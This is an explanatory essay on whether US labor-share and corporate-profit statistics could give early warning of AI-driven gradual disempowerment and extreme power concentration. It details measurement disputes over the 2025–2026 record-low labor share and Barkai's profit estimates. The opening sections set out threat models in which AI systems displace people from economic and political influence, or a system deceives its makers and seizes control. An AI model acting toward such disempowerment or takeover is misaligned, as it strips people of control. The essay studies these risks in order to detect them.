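# Measuring economic power concentration as an early warning of AI-driven disempowerment

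## What gradual disempowerment is and why economic figures might reveal it

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, David Duvenaud and three colleagues made the argument in January 2025, and a version of it appeared at a machine-learning conference that summer as *Position* (2025). It can happen even if AI systems do exactly what their operators ask, unlike the more familiar catastrophe in which a system deceives its makers and seizes control. People lose influence because firms, governments and media companies each find it in their interest to hand more tasks to AI, and nobody then has to pay or satisfy the people who used to do them.

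If that happens, some of it should show up in economic statistics. Firms pay wages because they need people, and national statisticians have recorded wages for decades. A fall in workers' share of national income, or a rise in the share going to a handful of companies, might therefore serve as an early-warning indicator, meaning a figure that reliably changes, and becomes known, early enough for people to prevent the harm. How well any existing figure does this depends on exactly what it is supposed to detect.

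### The economic argument

The argument starts from the observation that modern economies do plenty of damage but, on the whole, serve human interests. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons for this, neither of which depends on goodwill. The first is that markets depend on human labor, so firms have to offer workers something, and governments have a reason to keep the workforce healthy and educated. As Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." The second is that markets depend on human spending, so firms make what people want to buy.

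Now suppose that AI can do most kinds of work at lower cost than people can. A firm that keeps its human staff out of loyalty loses customers to one that replaces them. Wages become a shrinking share of national income. Most households live on wages, so their spending also becomes a smaller share of total demand, and firms sell a growing share of their output to other firms, governments and the owners of the machines. Firms then make more chips and power stations and less of what households would have bought, so the second tie weakens because the first one did. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by a nonprofit that gives career advice, extends this reasoning to the state. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies no longer has a selfish reason to look after its citizens, even if it still holds elections.

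Workers displaced by mills and looms could move to jobs that the machines could not do. The argument for gradual disempowerment holds only if AI can replace so many kinds of labor at once that few such jobs remain.

Wiblin raised an objection about ownership in the interview. If people own all the AI systems, they receive whatever those systems earn and should end up richer and more powerful than before. Duvenaud replied with the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly had no part in the giant new source of wealth that emerged. Duvenaud admitted that he could not decisively explain why people could not go on collecting a small rent forever. Raymond Douglas (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects that property rights will not protect human influence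 by default, and complains that many attempts to model the problem assume they will.

This seems to be the least secure step in the argument. The aristocracy lost ground slowly and to other people, and it is hard to know how much of that history applies to machines. Even if property rights hold, ownership protects people very unequally. *No, the K-shaped economy isn't over*, a 2026 economics newsletter, reports that the top 1% in the United States gets about a tenth of labor income and over half of capital income. If new income were divided the same way, every $10 that moved from labor to capital would cost that group about $1 and bring it more than $5.

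Other critics reject more of the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the assumption that AI advances without interruption or challenge from the public, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates such scenarios about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two forms of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's incomes rise, but the machine economy grows much faster and people have less say in what it produces. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs.

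Duvenaud expects the relative form to come first and thinks it could last a long time. Goods and services get cheaper and better, and the average person is comfortable. But once the machine economy has doubled enough times, something basic, perhaps land or electric power, becomes scarce again, and people have to outbid the machines for it. An acre that houses and feeds a family could instead hold equipment that earns far more, so its price rises. A household whose income rises more slowly eventually cannot afford the land, even if it earns more than its grandparents did.

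The designers of a warning system have to decide which form of disempowerment it should detect, because common measures of economic welfare (wages, consumption, poverty rates) respond mainly to the absolute form. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows how far the two forms can diverge. It analyzes a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling every input doubles output. In such an economy, wages are highest at one particular labor share, the fraction of value added that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits. That level depends only on how much capital there is per worker. While the actual labor share is above it, further automation both lowers the labor share and raises the average wage. The paper estimates that more automation would now have this effect in the United States.

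The model assumes competition, so it leaves out firms with power over prices, and its estimate could be off. Even so, its logic is enough to show that rising wages are no evidence against relative disempowerment. Much influence depends on having more than others, as when the larger donor gets the meeting or the higher bidder gets the land.

### Where the power goes

When most people lose influence, it may pass to a few other people or to AI systems that nobody effectively directs. Several economic indicators would look much the same in either case.

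The first outcome has the more careful definition. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt the sociologist Max Weber's account of power and call it an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favors, including over the resistance of others. Their extreme case has three parts, and all three have to be present:

- AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, which may be economic, political, military or a matter of controlling what people know and believe.
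- That actor uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people.
- The arrangement becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

On the economic side, Stead and Hobbs describe the large-scale displacement of labor income, a few AI developers capturing most of the value, and control over computing infrastructure that governments and whole industries cannot do without. They identify human redundancy as one route to entrenchment. People have kept a stake in the institutions they live under partly because those institutions needed their work, spending and military service, and automation could remove each of these needs.

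Monopolies and severe inequality already do harm without meeting the definition. According to 80,000 Hours, no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%. For an indicator of this outcome, there is therefore a wide range between an ordinary bad reading and the extreme, and someone has to decide what level within it should trigger a warning.

In the second outcome, there may be no winner. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a corporate board that tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems and sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. Government officials find that they do not understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. The board and the officials are still formally in charge. *Human empowerment in an AI society* compares this to an arms race, in which all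 the participants get stuck in a situation none of them wanted.

Concentration of power among a few people can also lead to gradual disempowerment. According to 80,000 Hours, the first firms and politicians to adopt AI gain from it and lose control only later. A founder who looks like the most powerful person in the economy might be passing along an AI's recommendations within a few years. The remedies also differ. Breaking up a dominant company could reduce concentration, but it might do nothing to prevent disempowerment, or even make it worse, because fiercer competition is one of the pressures that push people out of decisions.

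### The accounts behind the indicators

Most of the available indicators come out of one piece of bookkeeping. Value added is a firm's output minus the goods and services it bought in to make that output, and the sum over all firms is the country's GDP. Every dollar of value added is somebody's income. Leaving aside taxes on production, it divides into three parts:

value added = labor income + capital cost + pure profit

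In an economy with two firms, a mill that buys no inputs sells flour to a bakery for $40, and the bakery sells bread to households for $100. The mill adds $40 of value and the bakery adds $60, so GDP is $100, the price of the bread. Together, the firms pay $60 in wages.

They also own ovens, millstones and buildings worth $250. Capital cost is the yearly cost of using these assets, which is depreciation plus the return investors require. If the assets lose 5% of their value each year and investors require a 5% return, capital cost is 10% of $250, or $25. The rate varies considerably by type of asset. In a worked example from Barkai's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020), a firm's office space costs 5% of its value per year and its laptops cost 41%.

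The $15 left after wages and capital cost is pure profit. The firms' published accounts would show a larger profit. An accountant would subtract only wages and depreciation and, if the firms have no debt, report $27.50, which includes the $12.50 return that investors need to keep their money invested.

The table shows this economy and three ways in which it might change.

| | Value added | Labor income | Capital cost | Pure profit | Labor share |
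|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | $60 | $25 | $15 | 60% |
| Firms replace some workers with machines | $100 | $50 | $35 | $15 | 50% |
| Firms gain power over prices | $100 | $50 | $25 | $25 | 50% |
| AI quadruples output | $400 | $100 | $200 | $100 | 25% |

The labor share falls by the same amount in the second and third rows, but for different reasons. Barkai interprets a capital share that rises at labor's expense as a sign that firms are replacing workers with capital, and a rising share of pure profit as a sign of weaker competition. The last row shows relative disempowerment, since workers earn two-thirds more than they did at the start but their share of the economy has dropped by more than half.

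Three more terms belong to the third row. Market power is a firm's ability to hold its price above the cost of making one more unit. The markup is the price divided by that cost, so a markup of 1.2 means the price is 20% above it. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms dominate sales in a market. It is usually measured with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares and ranges from near 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly.

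All of these figures are better suited to detecting the first outcome than the second. If an industry had fifty firms competing hard, each run by AI systems that its human owners no longer understood, concentration would be low, markups thin and pure profit close to zero. An antitrust economist would call the industry healthy. Only the labor share would have changed, and it would have changed just as much if one billionaire had bought all fifty firms, because the income identity doesn't record who makes the decisions.

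### Three tests for an indicator

In May 2025 Douglas listed the open problems in measuring gradual disempowerment: which features of the world are relevant, how to measure and forecast them, how to assemble a representative set, and how to act on the results without turning them into targets that people game. He called this the project he most wished he could do himself, but said he was not working on it.

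The first is validity, or whether the figure tracks influence at all. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, raises this problem for measures of AI adoption. Programmers who let AI write all their code may have lost control of their work, or they may simply be getting more done, and the adoption rate is the same either way. The post suggests testing people who supervise AI more directly, by sending them decisions they ought to reject and seeing whether they approve them. The labor share has a similar weakness, because it would fall even in a country where citizens lived well off widely held stock and kept firm control of their government.

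The second test is accuracy, meaning whether the published number is close to the true one. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) splits value added into employee compensation, gross operating surplus and taxes on production less subsidies. The surplus includes both capital cost and pure profit, so economists have to estimate how much of it is each. In the bakery economy, if investors really require a 7% return and not 5%, capital cost is $30 and pure profit is $10, a third less than at 5%.

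The labor share is measured in several ways. Kulveit and colleagues used a US figure that had held at about 60%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives the latest official figure. The two figures belong to different series, so the gap between them does not measure a decline.

The third test is timeliness. Publication delays matter, but the greater risk is that people learn the figure only after the loss has become hard to reverse. A strike works only while employers need the strikers. If automation removes that leverage, even an accurate labor share published the following year would reach workers after they had lost their bargaining power. The early stages are also the least alarming, since the first organizations to hand decisions to AI mostly benefit. A useful indicator has to move during those stages, and by enough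 to convince people who have so far seen only the benefits.

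## Measuring the labor share of income

The labor share is the indicator most directly tied to the argument for gradual disempowerment, since it should fall as firms come to need people less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the official US figure at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Other estimates for 2026 range from just under 50% to more than 68%, and some of the economists who produced them deny that the share is at a record low.

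These economists mostly use the same national accounts, but they differ over which part of the economy to cover, what to count as pay, whether to subtract depreciation, and how to treat the self-employed and taxes on production.

### From the national accounts to a labor share

The calculation begins with a choice of sector. The Bureau's headline series covers nonfarm business, which made up about 76% of GDP in 2025. This is GDP minus the output of government, nonprofit institutions, households and farms. According to Money and Banking's primer *Labor's Declining Share*, the rest is excluded mainly because nonfarm businesses sell their output at market prices, whereas statisticians have to value government services at what they cost to produce. A public agency has no profit, so most of its measured output is pay, and adding government would raise the labor share. Adding owner-occupied housing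 would lower it, because the accounts credit homeowners with the rent they would otherwise pay, and almost no labor goes into producing that rent.

A narrower measure covers only nonfinancial corporations, which produce about 51% of GDP. Anyone who works for a corporation, even its founder, is normally its employee, so pay and profit are recorded separately.

Compensation includes wages and salaries, employers' contributions to benefit plans, and employers' payroll taxes. It covers the chief executive's bonus as well as the cleaner's wage. Jared Bernstein (2026) points out in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that the labor share can therefore rise because the highest earners are doing better, even while low earners fall behind.

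Pay in company shares is harder to count. The Bureau includes it when the shares vest or the employee exercises the option, not when the company makes the grant (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor*). If an engineer receives $200,000 of shares that vest in four years, the grant adds nothing to this year's measured labor income. If the share price triples in the meantime, it adds $600,000 in the year it vests. When companies move toward paying in shares, official pay at first understates what employees have earned and later depends partly on the stock market.

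Self-employment income is also hard to classify. A plumber who owns a van and tools earns a mixture of wages and return on capital, and the accounts don't separate the two. The Bureau assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly labor income as employees in their sector, and counts the rest of their income as capital income. Suppose employees in plumbing and law both average $45 an hour. A plumber who works 2,000 hours and clears $100,000 then has $90,000 of labor income and $10,000 of capital income. A law firm partner who works the same hours and clears $1 million also has $90,000 of labor income. The other $910,000 counts as capital income, even though the firm may own little capital.

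The effect of this rule has grown. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, economists Richard DiSalvo and Erica York of the Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, estimate that the part of self-employment income the Bureau's method assigns to capital rose from less than a fifth in 1990 to about half today. According to Money and Banking, the economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin had already attributed one third of the apparent decline in the headline share to the way the Bureau estimates labor income for the self-employed. Even with their correction, the average share for 2010–12 was just over 4 percentage points below the average for 1948–87. Giandrea and Sprague later published counterevidence in the Bureau's journal, so the one-third figure isn't settled.

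Restricting the calculation to corporations excludes self-employed people such as plumbers and lawyers with unincorporated practices, but some corporate profit is still payment for the owner's work. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 gave many owners a reason to turn their companies into pass-through businesses, whose profits go straight onto the owner's personal tax return. The owner of a consulting firm who once took a large salary could now take the same money as profit, so it no longer counted as labor income. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) estimates what the corporate labor share would have been if businesses had the legal forms they would have had before 1986. The change in legal form accounted for one third of the share's decline between 1978 and 2017, and most of the correction came from mid-sized service firms.

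The Bureau's denominator is gross output, which includes depreciation, the cost of replacing buildings, machines and software as they wear out. Computers and software wear out or become outdated quickly. As they make up more of the capital stock, depreciation takes up more of gross output and the labor share falls, even if owners have no more to spend than before.

Net output is therefore better for measuring how households divide the income they can use. It seems less clear that it is better for detecting disempowerment. According to the economic argument, a growing part of production will go into building and maintaining machines instead of supplying households. That production includes replacing worn-out chips, which the net share leaves out.

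The labor share also depends on how statisticians treat intellectual property. Suppose a firm sells $100 of services, buys no inputs from other firms, and pays $60 in wages, including $10 to programmers who write software for the firm's own use. If statisticians treat the programming as a running expense, value added is $100 and the labor share is 60%. If they treat the software as an investment, the firm has also produced a $10 asset, so value added is $110 and the labor share is 54.5%. US statisticians adopted the second treatment first for software and later for research and artistic works. *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng, 2020) found that this change explains the entire long-run decline in the US labor share. The new treatment may still be right, since software lasts for years and somebody owns it, but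 the decline depends on assigning all the income from these assets to capital.

Output at market prices includes taxes on production, such as sales taxes, property taxes and tariffs, because they are part of the price customers pay. Neither workers nor owners receive this money, so if the government raises tariffs, the measured labor share falls even when the division between workers and owners hasn't changed. The Bureau doesn't adjust for this.

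### One economy, three labor shares

DiSalvo and York break down US gross domestic income, which is GDP measured by adding up incomes, for the second quarter of 2026. It came to about $32.2 trillion at an annual rate. Every $100 of it was divided roughly as follows.

| Type of income | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | $41.50 |
| Employee benefits | $8.90 |
| Income of the self-employed and partnerships | $6.70 |
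| Corporate profits after tax, interest and rent | $16.60 |
| Corporate income tax | $2.80 |
| Taxes on production, including tariffs | $7.00 |
| Depreciation | $16.60 |

Someone who counts only employees' pay and divides by everything gets a labor share of 50.4%.

Also counting half of self-employment income as labor income, roughly what the Bureau's method now implies, brings labor's share to $53.75 out of $100, or about 54%.

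If the same person then subtracts depreciation and production taxes from the denominator, the labor share is $53.75 out of $76.40, or about 70%.

DiSalvo and York's preferred estimate of the labor share is 68.3%. They count only employees' pay as labor income, which lowers the share, but they subtract corporate income tax from the denominator, which raises it. Subtracting the tax is debatable because it measures capital income after the tax on profits but pay before income tax. With the corporate tax left in, their estimate would be about 66%.

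### The readings for 2025 and 2026

A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the headline share peaked at 66.2% in the fourth quarter of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, then the lowest on record. The share reached new lows of 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8% in the second, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026).

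The Bureau of Labor Statistics called the third-quarter figure of 53.0%, published on November 5, a new low, even though it was slightly higher than the previously published figure. At the end of September, the Bureau of Economic Analysis had revised the national accounts back to 2021, which raised the figures for the earlier quarters of 2026. Readers can calculate the revised percentages from the tables in the November release, because the labor share is proportional to unit labor costs divided by the price of output.

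| Quarter | Published before the September revision | On revised data |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 53.8% | about 53.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% | about 54.0% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% | about 53.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | | 53.0% |

On consistent data, the labor share fell by about a point between the first and third quarters of 2026. The simplest whole-economy measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was also at a low. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this measure was on course to be below half over a full year, for the only time since 1929.

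Longer comparisons need the same care. Crosby compares the 52.8% figure with 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000, which implies a fall of 11 points, but the earlier figure was published in 2017 and the later one in 2026. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists put the decline since the 1990s at about 7.5 points.

### The dispute over the record low

Several economists responded to the 2026 headlines by arguing that much of the decline is an artifact. Their arguments are easier to judge if the level of the labor share is kept separate from its trend. Subtracting an item from output always raises the level, but it changes the trend only if the item has grown or shrunk relative to the rest of output. If production taxes had always taken 7% of income, removing them would raise every year's labor share in the same proportion and would not change which year was the lowest.

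Using a net measure, DiSalvo and York find that employees received about 69% of income in the late 1940s, about 75% in the 1970s and 68.3% in 2026. They conclude that the labor share rose and then fell back, and is within its historical range. A decade earlier, the Heritage Foundation's *Labor's Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948* reached a similar conclusion. Its analysts found that removing self-employment income from the headline measure halved the fall between 1948 and 2014, to 4.3 percentage points, and that also removing the effects of faster depreciation eliminated it.

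Both arguments depend heavily on starting in the 1940s. On DiSalvo and York's figures, the employee share has dropped by almost 7 points since the 1970s. Income that clearly belongs to capital has risen from 17% of the net total in 2000 to 22.6%, with the largest jump in 2020 and 2021. Their correction substantially changes the account of the postwar decades, but their measure and the Bureau's have moved in the same direction since 2000. The comparison with the 1940s is still useful. Few people think American workers were powerless in 1948, so the present level cannot by itself be a sign of disempowerment.

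*The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026) bases its argument on how fast different types of income grew. Long works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. Between the first quarters of 2015 and 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68%, homeowners' and other rental income by 92%, taxes on production by 87%, and after-tax corporate profits by 113%. But dividends and interest paid by companies grew by only 52%, because companies kept most of the extra profit, and their undistributed earnings grew by 168%.

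Long is right that income that shifts away from wages doesn't all reach shareholders as cash. Companies retain some of it, which Long regards as good news because they can invest it. But managers and controlling shareholders decide where that money goes, so retained earnings are less reassuring to someone who wants to know who directs the economy.

Joel Prakken, a business forecaster, makes the most specific challenge in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor’s Share of Income* (2026). He subtracted production taxes from nonfarm business output, reasoning that businesses only pass this money on to the government, and found that the labor share had not declined between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. The adjustment matters more than it used to because tariffs have recently surged.

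Long's growth rates allow a rough check on this. If production taxes had grown only as fast as wages since 2015, they would take about 6.3 cents of each dollar of national income instead of 7.0, and the nonfarm labor share would be about half a percentage point higher. On revised data, the Bureau's share fell by about two-thirds of a point between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, so taxes could plausibly account for most of that decline. The share fell by a further point in the next two quarters, after Prakken's data end. Taxes seem unlikely to explain that as well, because they would have had to take roughly another cent and a half of every dollar within six months.

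Even after Prakken's correction, which removes production taxes, the labor share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022.

Other economists accept some of these corrections and still find a real decline. Lichtenberg reports that Abhay Duggirala of Goldman Sachs attributes about 40% of the 7.5-point fall to measurement (the relabeling of owners' pay as profit, faster depreciation, and pay in shares) and considers the other 4.5 points or so real. Bernstein, who served in the Biden administration, thinks that the tax-driven relabeling exaggerates the decline but that the rest reflects workers' weak bargaining position. Part of Bernstein's evidence is that before 2000 the labor share usually rose when unemployment was low, because workers could push for higher pay, but in 2026 it fell while unemployment was low.

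The economist Ernie Tedeschi looked at nonfinancial corporations, where pay and profit are easiest to tell apart. According to Traders Union's *Ernie Tedeschi*, adjusting for sector and depreciation generally produces a labor share that was flat or rising from 1973 to 2000 and fell consistently afterwards. Some of the owners who relabeled their salaries as profit are in this sector, so the true decline is probably smaller than the measured one. But Smith and colleagues estimate that relabeling explains only a third of the corporate decline.

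The table sets out what each adjustment does.

| Adjustment | Effect on the level | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the Bureau's split of self-employment income | Raises the recent level | Removes about a third of the headline fall to 2010–12, though Bureau economists dispute this |
| Undo the relabeling of owners' pay | Raises the corporate share | Removes a third of the corporate fall, 1978–2017 (Smith and colleagues) |
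| Subtract depreciation | Raises it by about 11 points | With self-employment excluded, removes the fall from 1948 to 2014 (Heritage Foundation) |
| Subtract production taxes | Raises it by about 4 points | Removes the fall from late 2022 to early 2026 and leaves that of 2000–2022 (Haver Analytics) |
| Treat intellectual property as an expense | Raises it | Removes the long-run fall, according to Koh and colleagues |
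| Count pay in shares when granted | Raises it while such pay is growing | Removes a small part of the fall since the 1990s |

These corrections overlap, so their effects can't be added together. For example, much of depreciation comes from software, and treating software as an expense already removes that part.

The evidence for a decline since about 2000 seems strong, because the decline appears in the headline series, Prakken's tax-adjusted series, the nonfinancial corporate sector and DiSalvo and York's net figures. Of the corrections described here, only the treatment of intellectual property seems able to eliminate it. Garga and Olivei (2026) find in *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston brief, that the decline since the pandemic is smaller but also appears under different definitions. The evidence for a decline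 since the 1940s is much weaker.

A warning system would benefit from tracking two series. The first is the headline labor share, which is timely and familiar to the public. The second is the labor share for nonfinancial corporations, with production taxes removed and shown both before and after depreciation. This second series would help show whether a new low in the headline share came from tariffs or from equipment wearing out faster.

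### How much of the decline comes from AI

Prakken calls a falling labor share the surefire marker that AI agents are being put to work. The reasoning uses the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far firms shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If machines become 10% cheaper relative to labor and firms respond by using about 10% more machines per worker, the elasticity is one, and spending on machines relative to wages stays about the same. This roughly matches the decades when the labor share was stable. AI agents can replace workers almost perfectly in some occupations, so firms there should respond to the same price drop by increasing their use of AI per worker by more than 10%. Capital's share of income would then rise as AI gets cheaper.

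There is good reason to expect AI to lower the labor share, but most of the decline so far came too early for AI to have caused it. The McKinsey Global Institute found that three-quarters of the fall in the US labor share between 1947 and 2016 took place after 2000. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2024) also documents declines in other countries and in various industries, and considers changes in technology and in product, labor and capital markets as possible causes.

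Economists have proposed many explanations for the earlier decline, including automation, competition from China, weaker unions, and large firms with high profits and small wage bills. Grossman and Oberfield (2021) reviewed this literature in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* and concluded that the papers together explain the decline many times over. For example, a more recent estimate by Byunghee Choi and Choongryul Yang, cited in the Cato Institute's *Capitalists of the World Aren’t Uniting Against Workers*, attributes 45% of the decline between the late 1990s and 2019 to firms hiring and firing less. Adding Goldman's 40% for measurement leaves only 15% for automation, market power, trade and unions together. The periods don't match exactly, but most of these causes have supporters who would attribute more than 15% of the decline to that cause alone.

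Grossman and Oberfield pay particular attention to studies that compare industries or regions. A study might find that the labor share fell further in industries that bought more robots, then scale that difference up to the whole economy. But those industries may also have faced more import competition, and workers who left them may have raised the labor share elsewhere. Anyone who estimates the effect of AI by comparing industries that use a lot of it with those that use little faces the same difficulties.

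Opinions differ on how much AI has contributed to the decline since the pandemic. Analysts quoted by S&P Global (2026) describe it as a leading contributor, and point to heavy investment in data centers and to firms that have delayed hiring. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (2026) that the productivity gains behind the falling share largely predate the AI boom and came from older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. Garga and Olivei find that technological change, which includes much more than AI, plays some role in the decline across industries. They find more limited evidence for a pure increase in market power.

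*AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (Krugman 2026) describes an indirect way AI could lower the labor share. Data centers use vast amounts of capital but employ very few people, so when investors fund them instead of houses or factories, demand for labor falls and wages grow more slowly. This could happen before AI replaced any workers, so a fall in the labor share during a building boom would be weak evidence of how many jobs AI can do.

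The figures allow a rough upper limit on AI's direct contribution. The labor share fell from about 54.7% in the first quarter of 2024, on revised data, to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026. If AI had caused all of that fall, it would account for 1.7 percentage points, less than a quarter of the decline since the 1990s. Its contribution could be larger only if AI had affected the share before 2024 or if something else was pushing the share up at the same time.

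In Bernstein's equation, the percentage change in the labor share is approximately the growth in hourly compensation minus the growth in prices and productivity. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly compensation grew by 4.5%, the price of nonfarm output by 4.1% and productivity by 2.1%. The equation gives a fall of 1.7%, close to the 1.6% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). These are percentages of the share itself, which fell by about 0.9 percentage points. Hourly compensation still grew by 1.0% more than consumer prices, so the average worker's hour bought slightly more even though the labor share fell. Relative disempowerment would produce the same pattern on a larger scale.

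The labor share fell for different reasons in the two most recent quarters. In the second quarter of 2026, output prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0% and hourly compensation at 4.0%, while productivity grew at an ordinary 2.1%. Most of that quarter's fall therefore came from inflation, which Roytburg links to oil, and pay may catch up once prices settle. In the third quarter, prices rose at only 2.0% and compensation at 2.9%, but productivity grew at 3.6%. Firms increased output at a rate of 3.7% with almost no increase in hours worked.

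The third quarter is closer to what automation by AI would look like, but it is a single quarter of a volatile series, and productivity can rise for many other reasons. Garga and Olivei also found that the post-pandemic decline was spread across many industries, which does not fit well with AI as the cause, because its effects should have appeared first in a few industries, such as software and customer service. If the labor share began to fall much faster in those industries than elsewhere, with prices steady and productivity rising, that would be considerably stronger evidence for AI as the cause than anything in the 2026 data.

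## Separating profit from the return on capital

In the third quarter of 2026, workers in US nonfarm businesses received 53 cents of each dollar of value added. Some of the other 47 cents went to the government as taxes on production, and much of it paid for buildings, machines and software, so only the remainder was pure profit. The labor share can fall by the same amount whether firms replace workers with machines or gain power over prices, but only greater power over prices necessarily raises pure profit.

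To separate pure profit from the return on capital, economists estimate what capital costs and subtract it from the income that doesn't go to workers. Firms own most of their capital, so there is no bill for this cost, and estimates of pure profit depend heavily on the assumptions used to calculate it.

### The capital-cost formula

Imagine that a firm buys a machine for $100 on January 1 and sells it on December 31. The firm could have earned $5 by investing the money elsewhere. The machine loses $7 of its value through wear and age, but the price of such machines rises by 2%, which gives back $2. A year's use of the machine has therefore cost the firm $10, or 10% of its value. In general:

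capital cost = (required return + depreciation rate − expected price gains) × value of the capital stock

pure profit = value added − labor income − capital cost

A hypothetical economy has value added of $100, labor income of $55, a capital stock of $200 and no taxes. The table shows how its pure profit depends on what the economist assumes about capital.

| Assumption | Capital stock | Yearly cost rate | Capital cost | Pure profit |
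|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost of capital | $200 | 10% | $20 | $25 |
| High cost of capital | $200 | 15% | $30 | $15 |
| Low cost, plus $50 of unrecorded capital | $250 | 10% | $25 | $20 |

The labor share is 55% in every row. The unrecorded capital could be a brand, a trained workforce or a way of organizing work. Firms pay to build these, but statisticians don't count them as assets.

The $20 in the last row is correct only if firms spent nothing on this capital during the year. As Barkai shows, any such spending is uncounted output, so it has to be included in value added. If firms spent $5 on their brands, true value added is $105 and pure profit is $25 again. If they spent $10, pure profit is $30, which is more than the economist would have found by ignoring the brands. Unrecorded capital makes measured profit too high when firms are mostly using capital they built up in the past,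 and too low when they are adding to it quickly.

### Barkai's estimate

Barkai applied this method to US nonfinancial corporations from 1984 to 2014, using a version of the formula that also allows for corporate taxes. The required return was an average of what firms paid on their debt and the return shareholders expected, weighted by the market values of debt and equity. Nobody can observe the return shareholders expect, so Barkai set it at the yield on 10-year government bonds plus 5 percentage points.

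Interest rates fell steeply over these three decades, and the required return on capital fell with them, from 11.3% to 6.3%. Firms did not add enough capital to offset its lower cost, so capital costs fell from 32% of value added to 25%. If machines had been replacing labor, capital's share should have risen. The labor share also fell, by about 11% of its initial level. The share of pure profit rose by 13.5 percentage points, from −5.6% to 7.9%. In 2014 that increase was worth about $1.2 trillion, or $14,600 for each employee in the sector.

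Taken literally, the negative number for 1984 means that the average corporation earned less than its investors required, which is odd. In a 2016 draft of the paper, summarized on AcaWiki, Barkai put the profit share at 2.2% in 1984 and 15.7% in 2014. These levels are higher because the draft's estimates of capital cost were about 8 points lower. The increase was 13.5 points in both versions, which suggests that a warning system should rely more on changes in the profit share than on its level.

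Barkai also tested whether the increase depends on the official depreciation rates. Halving or doubling them left it between 12.3 and 13.4 points. The effect is small because a higher depreciation rate raises the cost of using each dollar of capital but also leaves less capital from past purchases.

Unrecorded capital made little difference either. Adding existing estimates of what firms had invested in advertising, market research, training and organization explained about 1 point of the increase. Barkai then tried many hypothetical cases and found that, to explain even half of the increase, the missing capital had to be worth at least $22 trillion in 2014, over 50% more than all the capital BEA had recorded. It also had to lose no more than 10% of its value each year, whereas the estimates for advertising and similar spending imply a loss of 44%.

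### Factorless income

Karabarbounis and Neiman (2018), in *Accounting for Factorless Income*, start from the same subtraction but call the result factorless income rather than profit. It is the income that remains after measured payments to labor and estimated payments to capital. This remainder could be pure profit, a return on capital that the statistics miss, or a sign that the economist has assumed the wrong required return. They attribute the whole remainder to each explanation in turn and check whether the history it implies is believable.

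If the remainder is all profit, the profit share of US business averaged just under 20% between 1960 and 1980, fell to about zero in the early 1980s, and recovered to about 15% by the 2000s. Barkai's data begin near the low point. Barkai and Benzell (2018), in *70 Years of US Corporate Profits*, later extended the method back to 1946 and found much the same pattern, with profits in 2015 above their 1984 level but below their early postwar level. The two sides largely agree on the numbers, but as with the labor share, the apparent trend depends on the starting date.

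Karabarbounis and Neiman are more bothered by how closely this profit share follows interest rates. Its correlation with the real interest rate (the yield on 10-year government bonds minus expected inflation) is −0.91, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When they repeated the calculation with a constant real rate of 5%, the profit share rose by only a few percentage points after the early 1980s, compared with nearly 20 in the original calculation. The connection may be real, since cheap credit helps companies buy their competitors, but market power would have to have responded quickly to interest rates for half a century to explain the correlation.

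The same method also produces large swings in housing-sector profits. Much of that sector's income is the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, and it is hard to see how homeowners could gain and lose market power over themselves.

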